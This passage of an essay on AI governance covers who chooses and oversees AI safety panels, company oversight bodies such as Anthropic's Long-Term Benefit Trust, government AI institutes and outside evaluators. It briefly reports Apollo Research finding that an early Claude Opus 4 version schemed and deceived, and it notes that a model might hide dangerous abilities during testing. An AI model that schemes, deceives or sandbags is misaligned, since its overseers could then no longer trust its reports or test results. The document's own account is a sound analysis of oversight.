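Bengio has chaired the Safety Report since its first edition, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's panel. According to Kahl, Bengio also chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, and his office was one of the three that reviewed the panel's candidates. The UN also nominated Gill to the Safety Report's advisory panel.

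The overlap is smaller among the other members. Besides Bengio, at least four of the UN panel's 40 members have worked on the Safety Report, two as senior advisers, one as India's nominee and one as a writer of the first edition. Ten of the EU panel's 60 members, counting Bengio, contributed to the 2026 edition. Maksym Andriushchenko led a chapter, Charlotte Stix helped write it, and Fredrik Heintz was a senior adviser. Six others reviewed the edition informally, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU panel. Bengio is the only person on both panels.

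More than 2,600 people applied to the UN alone, so the world does not seem short of candidates, but it is short of people famous enough to lead. Kahl suggests that one appointment may lead to another, since Britain cited Bengio's seat on an earlier UN advisory board as a credential when it made him chair. Each institution may have judged him independently or relied on the previous one's judgement, and outsiders cannot tell which.

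The three bodies do different jobs. The EU panel can warn a regulator about a particular model, while the Safety Report reviews research for governments that may have no such regulator. The Safety Report's 2026 edition covered only risks from the most advanced AI, partly to avoid repeating the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Someone who leads both the Safety Report and the UN panel can keep them from duplicating each other.

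But these panels add less as checks on one another. If three panels warn that companies could lose control of AI agents, a minister may count three independent opinions, when one scientist helped to form all of them. Tucker and colleagues thought the UN report emphasised advanced AI and catastrophic risk much more than the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this was a reasonable priority. Still, a government that doubted Bengio's priorities in the Safety Report would have found similar ones in the UN report, and the UN panel published no method showing how it had arrived at them.

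Kahl proposes that each institution consider an expert's other roles when they bear on the job it is offering. A firmer rule would stop anyone from leading two such bodies at once. Bengio could then have joined the UN panel as an ordinary member while another scientist served as co-chair. The panel's members elected him co-chair on 3 March 2026, and the resolution required only that one co-chair come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

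## Oversight bodies set up by AI companies

A company that sets up its own oversight body is also the organisation under review, so it has more reason than most governments to choose friendly members. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up such a body, with different powers. Google's council could only advise. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts but only advises on the company's policies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, so neither is an advisory body.

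| Body | Who chose the first members | Who chooses successors | Who can remove members | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI ethics council (2019) | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, then Meta together with the co-chairs it had picked | A committee of sitting members; trustees make the formal appointment | The trustees, but not over a member's rulings | Meta, the trustees and a majority of the board, acting together |
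| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | The board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board, within an agreement with California's attorney general |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's executives | The trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | The trustees, by not re-electing someone after a one-year term | Ordinary shareholders can end the Trust by an 85 per cent vote; the Trust can withdraw if the board agrees |

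### Google's council and Meta's board

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI, and planned four meetings for that year. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her past statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

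Google picked the members without an open call or a published rule on the mix of views it wanted. A rule would not have satisfied the petitioners, who thought James's opinions were disqualifying, but Google could have cited it to defend the choice. The other members had no protection either, and lost their seats in a dispute mostly about James.

Meta, then called Facebook, gave up more control when it created the Oversight Board, which decides whether the company was right to remove posts or leave them up. Facebook picked four co-chairs and chose the other initial members with them. The board had 20 members by May 2020. Under its charter, a committee of members now chooses candidates, and the company and the public may suggest names. The trustees of a separate trust can dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling the company dislikes. Facebook put $130 million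 into that trust at the start, so it could not punish an unwelcome ruling by stopping members' pay.

On paper, members of Meta's Oversight Board are harder to remove than those of a US federal committee, whom an agency head can usually dismiss at will. But Meta has to follow only the board's rulings on individual posts, not its advice about the policies behind them. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and three months later the board complained that the company had announced the changes hastily. Meta may have found it easier to give up control over the members because their rulings affect it so little.

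### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as one of its members. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

The committee gained much of its formal power from a government. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it and can appoint and remove all its directors. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee, which belongs to the Foundation, order changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

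As at most US non-profits, the Foundation's sitting directors elect new ones, so the committee also comes from a board that chooses its own members. Many of those directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and may observe the company's board without voting.

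The committee also has to choose to act, because Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release after an internal group has assessed it. OpenAI's directors have learned how hard it is to use a formal power against a popular chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but employees revolted, investors objected, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

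### How Anthropic designed its Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it created a new class of shares, Class T, and gave them all to a trust run by five trustees. The shares have no real economic value, but they let the trustees elect some of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements to prevent them from having a financial interest in the company.

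In 2024, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elected one of the company's five directors and was due to elect two from July and three from November. These figures come from a news report quoted in the online discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay. According to the same report, Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, although Anthropic says they do so "in consultation with Anthropic".

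*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the Trust, describes a safeguard for investors. A large enough majority of stockholders could override the trustees, and the majority required would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The lawyers wrote that Anthropic regarded the Trust as a modest experiment.

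### The present trustees

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, the defence science group that picks its own members (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

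The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a rule against owning shares does little to keep trustees independent if they can go straight to a senior post at the company. A waiting period of a year or two would be easy to add.

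The trustees' expertise has changed as well. Christiano, now at the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first five. None of the current four made their career in AI safety, the first item on Anthropic's list of the expertise it wants. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's share filing, concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Trustees from other fields can still ask hard questions, but they would have more trouble judging a claim by Anthropic's staff that a model's dangerous abilities were under control.

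### How much of the board the Trust controls

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out who controls the company, whose shares began trading on 19 November. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on other shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

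The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company against releasing it and replace directors if the directors ignored them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

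The Trust can lose its majority on the board when one of its seats is vacant. When Anthropic filed in October, one of the Trust's four seats was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break a tie. The Trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat.

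The filing also introduced a check on the Trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, explains that one of the Trust's four directors is "designated". If the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let Anthropic's employees decide by vote. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?* On this account, the Trust controls three seats, the founders control three, and employees could decide the seventh in a dispute. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

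An employee vote has some merit. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because the staff would not accept their decision, and a trust that Anthropic's staff opposed might lose in the same way. A vote would at least settle such a dispute by a known procedure. But many employees own shares in the company, and the trustees hold no shares because a financial stake might sway them.

### What it would take to end the Trust

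The Trust's special share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint holding company for 90 days, and they can also give it up ten years after the listing. 凤凰网 reports that the Trust then continues until 85 per cent of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves. According to KSL, Anthropic said it was planning for such changes in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

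An 85 per cent vote is very hard to win. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 per cent of the company, so the founders together own roughly 10 per cent. If every share counted in the vote, they could block it with allies who held just over another 5 per cent. But each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, so the charities and others who receive those shares could eventually matter more.

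Critics of the Trust once worried that a few big investors, such as Amazon and Google, could assemble the stockholder majority needed to override it. Outsiders could not tell, because Anthropic had not published the threshold. The threshold is 85 per cent, which removes much of this worry, and Amazon and Google hold a class of shares that normally carries no vote.

Before the filing, loops also objected that the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were secret, and that the voting agreement might constrain the Trust's choice of directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, similarly criticized the undisclosed rules. The filing disclosed important limits on the Trust, including the employee vote, only weeks before the public could buy shares.

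### Does the Trust protect independence?

Defenders of the Trust have a good case that Anthropic's leaders do not simply control it. The trustees own no shares, the chief executive cannot dismiss them, and they alone elect their successors. Few company boards answer to people with so little to gain from the company's profits. If investors wanted Anthropic to release a dangerous model quickly, they could not vote out the directors chosen by the Trust.

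Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, have a say in later appointments and have now hired one of the trustees. The trustees also depend on the company for much of what they know about its models, and some commentators have suggested giving them full-time staff whom Anthropic cannot dismiss. Frazier called relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also wrote that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

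There is no public example so far of the Trust removing a director or openly opposing management. It may have had no reason to, or it may have settled disagreements in private. The Trust's formal rules are good evidence that investors can't easily capture it, but outsiders don't know how it would behave in a serious dispute with the founders.

### How a self-selecting panel drifts

A body that chooses its own successors can also lose its variety of opinion over time. Suppose a 12-member panel splits 8 to 4 on whether advanced AI needs strict regulation. Each year two of the eight and one of the four leave, and the remaining nine elect three replacements.

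In the first year, the nine voting members split 6 to 3. If a simple majority can fill a seat, the six can give all three open seats to people who share their view, making the panel 9 to 3. The split becomes 10 to 2 after the second year, 11 to 1 after the third, and 12 to 0 after the fourth. This can happen without any plan, as long as the majority believes each year that the candidates who agree with it have better judgement.

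Now suppose a candidate needs three-quarters of the votes. Three-quarters of nine is 6.75, so seven members must agree, and the majority of six needs at least one vote from the minority for every appointment. The obvious bargain is to give two seats to the larger group and one to the smaller, which keeps the panel at 8 to 4.

One unlucky year can undo this protection. If two of the four leave and only one of the eight, the remaining nine split 7 to 2, and the seven can fill every empty seat on their own. The supermajority rule can also cause deadlock. If neither side compromises and the seats stay empty, the panel shrinks to nine members, then six, then three. At each stage the larger group has two-thirds of the votes but cannot appoint anyone.

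Anthropic's Trust, which has five seats and one-year terms, could drift much faster. If a simple majority is enough to elect a trustee, three trustees who disagreed with the other two could replace them both within a year.

### Remedies for drift

Term limits can make drift worse. In the 12-member example, the minority disappears because people leave and the majority picks their replacements, so faster turnover would speed this up. A single long term does at least free members from worrying about renewal. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, serve one term of up to 12 years and cannot be re-elected.

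Each house of the German parliament elects half of the constitutional court's judges, and a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes. For decades the main parties have reached that threshold by sharing out the right to nominate. In July 2025 this arrangement broke down when conservative members refused to support a Social Democratic nominee, and the lower house postponed the election of three judges until September. Parliament had already amended the constitution in 2024 so that if one house fails to fill a seat in time, the other can fill it. A self-selecting panel with a supermajority rule needs a similar fallback, such as an outside body that fills any seat left empty for six months.

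In India, a group of the Supreme Court's most senior judges has controlled appointments to the higher courts since the 1990s, which has made it hard for governments to pack those courts. Parliament tried to replace this group with a commission that included the law minister and two eminent outsiders, but in 2015 the Supreme Court struck the commission down by four votes to one. The dissenting judge, Jasti Chelameswar, criticised the existing system's secrecy. The judges had good reason to distrust the government's part in the commission, but they were also ruling on their own power to choose their colleagues.

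Research on company boards supports the worry that people choose others like themselves. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found in 1995 that new directors tended to resemble the chief executive in characteristics such as age and education when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and the existing directors when the board was more powerful. In 1999 Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack found that companies appointed fewer independent directors when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee. Both studies found correlations among ordinary companies, so they don't show how an appointment rule would affect a panel of experts. Still, the second study raises concern about a nominating committee that includes Anthropic's president and can challenge one of the Trust's choices.

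Outside nominators address the problem more directly. In the 12-member example, an outside body that filled one of the three seats each year could keep the minority at four if it always chose somebody with the minority's view. The outside body would need a reason to do so, such as a published duty to balance the panel, and would have to be independent of the company. Anthropic takes part in consultations over new trustees, which does not meet that condition. Outsiders do not guarantee independence, however. In 2009, Nuno Garoupa and Tom Ginsburg compared countries' judicial councils, many of which mix judges with outside members, and found little evidence that having a council made courts more independent overall.

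To fill the Trust's empty seat, the trustees could ask several scientific societies and safety research groups for nominations, require all four trustees to agree on the appointment, and publish the reasons for their choice. A three-quarters rule would let three trustees outvote the fourth.

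## Who oversees AI evaluators and government AI institutes

Panels and trustees who judge whether an AI model is safe mostly rely on test results from the company that built it, government AI institutes or outside evaluators. The rules on balance and open nomination that bind many panels generally do not apply to these organisations, where a minister, a founder or a small board chooses the leaders.

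### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament has never passed a law to establish it, so ministers can change its purpose without a vote. They did so in February 2025, when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, had said the government would make it an arm's-length body, with more distance from ministers, but Parliament has not yet passed a law to do this.

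The institute's directors have been government officials or advisers. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had been a senior official in the prime minister's office. Ilott now holds the department's top AI post on an interim basis and is responsible for the institute, according to the official biography *Ollie Ilott*. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced Ilott. In August 2026 the institute named Henry de Zoete as director. De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

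The AI Security Institute publicly advertised for a director in *Director AISI*, so the job was open to outsiders at some point. The salary, between £100,000 and £162,500, is far below what AI companies pay their senior researchers, which narrows the field to people who want the job for reasons other than pay.

The institute has close ties to ministers through Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who used to lead governance work at OpenAI. In August 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting to the prime minister and the science secretary and splitting time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). This gives the institute's findings a quick route to the prime minister. But the British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.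 An adviser who helps attract that investment may find it awkward to publish a damaging test result about one of those companies.

Outside advisers have had a smaller part. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government created in 2023, which had an external advisory board of seven. Two members were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and one was a senior doctor. The other four were the head of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security and the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit. The government chose all seven, and the board was "external" only in that most members worked outside the taskforce. It could help officials understand a threat, but it was badly placed to object if ministers suppressed a finding.

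### The US testing centre in 2026

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and said "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

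Carvao (2025) saw the centre turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought its core mission had continued under a new name. The centre's duties partly support both views. It kept the job of testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and gained the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. An organisation that must defend an industry abroad has a reason to be lenient with it at home, regardless of who its director is.

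The Commerce Department chooses that director, and in 2026 it chose three. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April the department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then changed its mind while Burns was still completing the paperwork to start. It instead appointed Chris Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at the research non-profit MITRE, according to MeriTalk. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the department gave CyberScoop no details of why. Arvind Raman, whom the Senate had confirmed as director of NIST in May (ANSI, 2026), then became acting head while continuing to run NIST.

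The centre's bigger loss of control was over publication. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. News outlets reported a week later that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while officials carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, as one of those officials.

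There is a reasonable case for secrecy. Officials worried that people could use the newest models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker choose one. But a government can withhold dangerous details and still publish a conclusion, as it does with other security research. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that its public work on weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them.

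The halt was not complete. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported order to stop. The centre has also kept issuing guidance on method, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks, which NIST has opened to comment until 22 February 2027. If officials allow reports about Chinese models and hold back those about American ones, the public will get a misleading picture, even when every published report is accurate.

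The page uses the centre's latest name. In September, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the centre's name changed to match.

It has become harder to tell who the centre reports to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It says Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

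Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the UK institute's. A White House official also blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anybody has changed a result, but outsiders have few ways to find out. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August and had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

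A better procedure for choosing the director would have changed little. The order to stop publishing came from officials outside the Commerce Department, and even a highly qualified director would have had to obey it or resign.

### Two American advisory bodies on AI

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee at the start of 2021 to advise the president and the government's AI coordinating office. The commerce secretary, whose department sponsors the committee, appoints its members and must consider recommendations from Congress, industry, non-profits, scientists, and the defence and law enforcement communities. The committee is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Its first members, appointed in 2022, included professors, a trade union official, civil society researchers, and employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Nvidia and Anthropic.

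The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board advised on using AI safely in power grids, transport and other essential services. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, announced its 22 members in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and several companies that run critical infrastructure, such as Delta Air Lines. Civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials were also members.

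Critics objected that companies were advising the government on dangers in their own products. Mayorkas answered that chief executives can commit their companies to follow the advice, which a professor can't do. The board's main product, a framework published in November 2024, set out voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators. It made sense to include people who could agree to those responsibilities, but they would have been poor judges of whether voluntary responsibilities were enough.

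The law under which Mayorkas set up the board lets the secretary exempt such bodies from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including its rule on fair balance. It also did not protect members from dismissal. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the department's acting secretary issued a memo ending the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, including the heads of some of the world's richest companies, and told them they could reapply. The memo also removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone networks. The same day, Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the AI board.

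### METR, Apollo Research and AVERI

A new president does not change who oversees non-profit evaluators. The boards of US evaluators such as METR, like the OpenAI Foundation's, usually choose their own new directors, starting from directors the founders chose. No rule requires these boards to include, for example, someone who doubts that AI is dangerous.

METR, which grew out of another research non-profit in 2023, relies mainly on donations. It has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

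Apollo Research, based in London, studies whether AI models deceive the people who use and supervise them. It began with philanthropic money and has also taken commercial work. A contract with an AI company gives it a financial reason to please that company. METR avoids this incentive by refusing fees.

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI employee on the EU's scientific panel, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies. It does not test models itself. Fortune reported at the time that AVERI had raised $7.5 million from foundations and individuals, including non-executive employees of leading AI companies. Another backer was an insurer of AI products, which could benefit if audits became routine. Because AVERI needs no access to unreleased models, AI companies have less leverage over it than over METR, but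 they also have less need to listen to it.

If each organisation published a short statement of who chose its directors, what it accepts from companies and what it signed to get access, outsiders would learn more from that than from the directors' biographies.

### When the company controls access

An evaluator's board has no power over the terms on which an AI company lets the evaluator test a new model, or over whether the company invites it back. This would be true even of an ideal board, where scientific societies nominated the directors, none of them had ties to an AI company, and nobody could remove them before their terms ended. The company decides which version of the model to share and for how many days, whether the testers can see the model's reasoning or switch off its safeguards, and whether its lawyers will read the report first. If it dislikes the report, it can invite a different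 evaluator next time.

In April 2025 METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, and said it had limited access to information about the model. It got more information about GPT-5, released that August, including OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about how the model was trained. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published report because the company had shared sensitive information. It said no other report on its website had been subject to this. METR therefore had better access but less freedom to publish, even though it had refused fees.

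Criticism from an evaluator working under an access agreement can still become public. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its own report on the model and said it had fixed most of the problem before release. Independence is supposed to protect unwelcome conclusions like this one, but the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to publish it. If a company withheld such advice, outsiders would have no record of it, so the published cases probably make evaluators look freer than they are.

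Government institutes have more leverage, since companies want good relations with governments and may need information that only intelligence agencies have. Their access is still voluntary in the United States and Britain. Trump's June order invites companies to share a model with the government up to 30 days before a wider release, and Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft allowed 90. NIST says the US centre relies on voluntary agreements with developers. A government tester also answers to the government, which can stop it from publishing, as happened to the US centre.

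A good board can decide which terms to refuse. It can set a minimum, such as two weeks of access and a right to publish a summary, and require staff to reject anything less. It can publish the terms of each agreement, as METR did when it disclosed OpenAI's right of approval. It can also make sure that the organisation does not depend too heavily on any one company to survive. These powers are the best reason to care who sits on an evaluator's board. They weaken when several evaluators compete for the same invitation, because a company turned down by one can go to another with lower standards.

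### Accrediting evaluators or assigning them

A public body could strengthen evaluators by accrediting them. The VET AI Act, a US Senate bill from Democrat John Hickenlooper and Republican Shelley Moore Capito, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside checks on AI systems. An advisory committee would recommend qualifications for the people doing the checks. Whoever appointed that committee would influence who could become an evaluator, so there would still be a question of who should choose the committee's members.

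California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. The attorney general would also have written conflict-of-interest rules, including disclosure of each body's directors and donors, but the bodies would have picked their own directors. The bill did not become law that year. Critics disliked giving companies legal protection in exchange for a certificate from a body the companies had chosen. If a company can pick among several approved certifiers, each certifier has a reason to be a little more lenient than its competitors.

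Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show the risk of letting companies choose their own evaluators. US regulators had formally recognised the main rating agencies, but banks chose and paid the agency that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities failed. In 2010 the Senate voted for Al Franken's proposal to have a board assign an agency to each such security. Congress replaced the proposal with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, never set up the board.

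Better evidence for assigning auditors comes from India. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. The economists reported in 2013 that auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to wrongly call a factory compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution.

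This experiment is the strongest evidence that who picks and pays the tester can change the result, because it assigned factories at random. It does not isolate the effect of how testers were assigned, since it also changed their pay and added repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model's abilities. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but evaluators do not yet agree on how to show that a model would not hide a dangerous ability during a test.

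Having a separate fund administrator assign and pay AI evaluators follows the same logic as the Gujarat experiment. The main objection is that few organisations can test the most advanced models, so random assignment might send a specialist in biological weapons to test a model's hacking abilities. The administrator could instead match evaluators to tasks and rotate them, but this would give it more discretion to favour some of them. Companies would also worry about sharing secrets with testers they had not vetted. The administrator would also need to be independent, because if the Commerce Department or the White House ran the fund, the people who stopped the US centre's reports could also decide who tests each American model.

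Some advocates of AI audits look to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors in the US, as a model. Congress set the rules for its membership in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The SEC appoints its five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified public accountants, so the profession under review cannot hold a majority. The board is funded by fees on listed companies, so no single company can cut off its money. The law also restricted the dismissal of members, but in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to remove them at will. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, and another chair stepped down in 2025 after a new head of the SEC asked her to. Both departures followed a change of president.

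Rules already in force mostly let companies choose their own evaluators. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large AI developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not make them hire any. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate any model that carries systemic risk, unless they can show that the model is similar to one already found safe, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find them. The company still chooses the evaluators. After a model's release, the code also requires companies to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, and bars companies from retaliating when those evaluators publish findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain safety rules. These protections may matter more to an evaluator than a change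 in who sits on its board.
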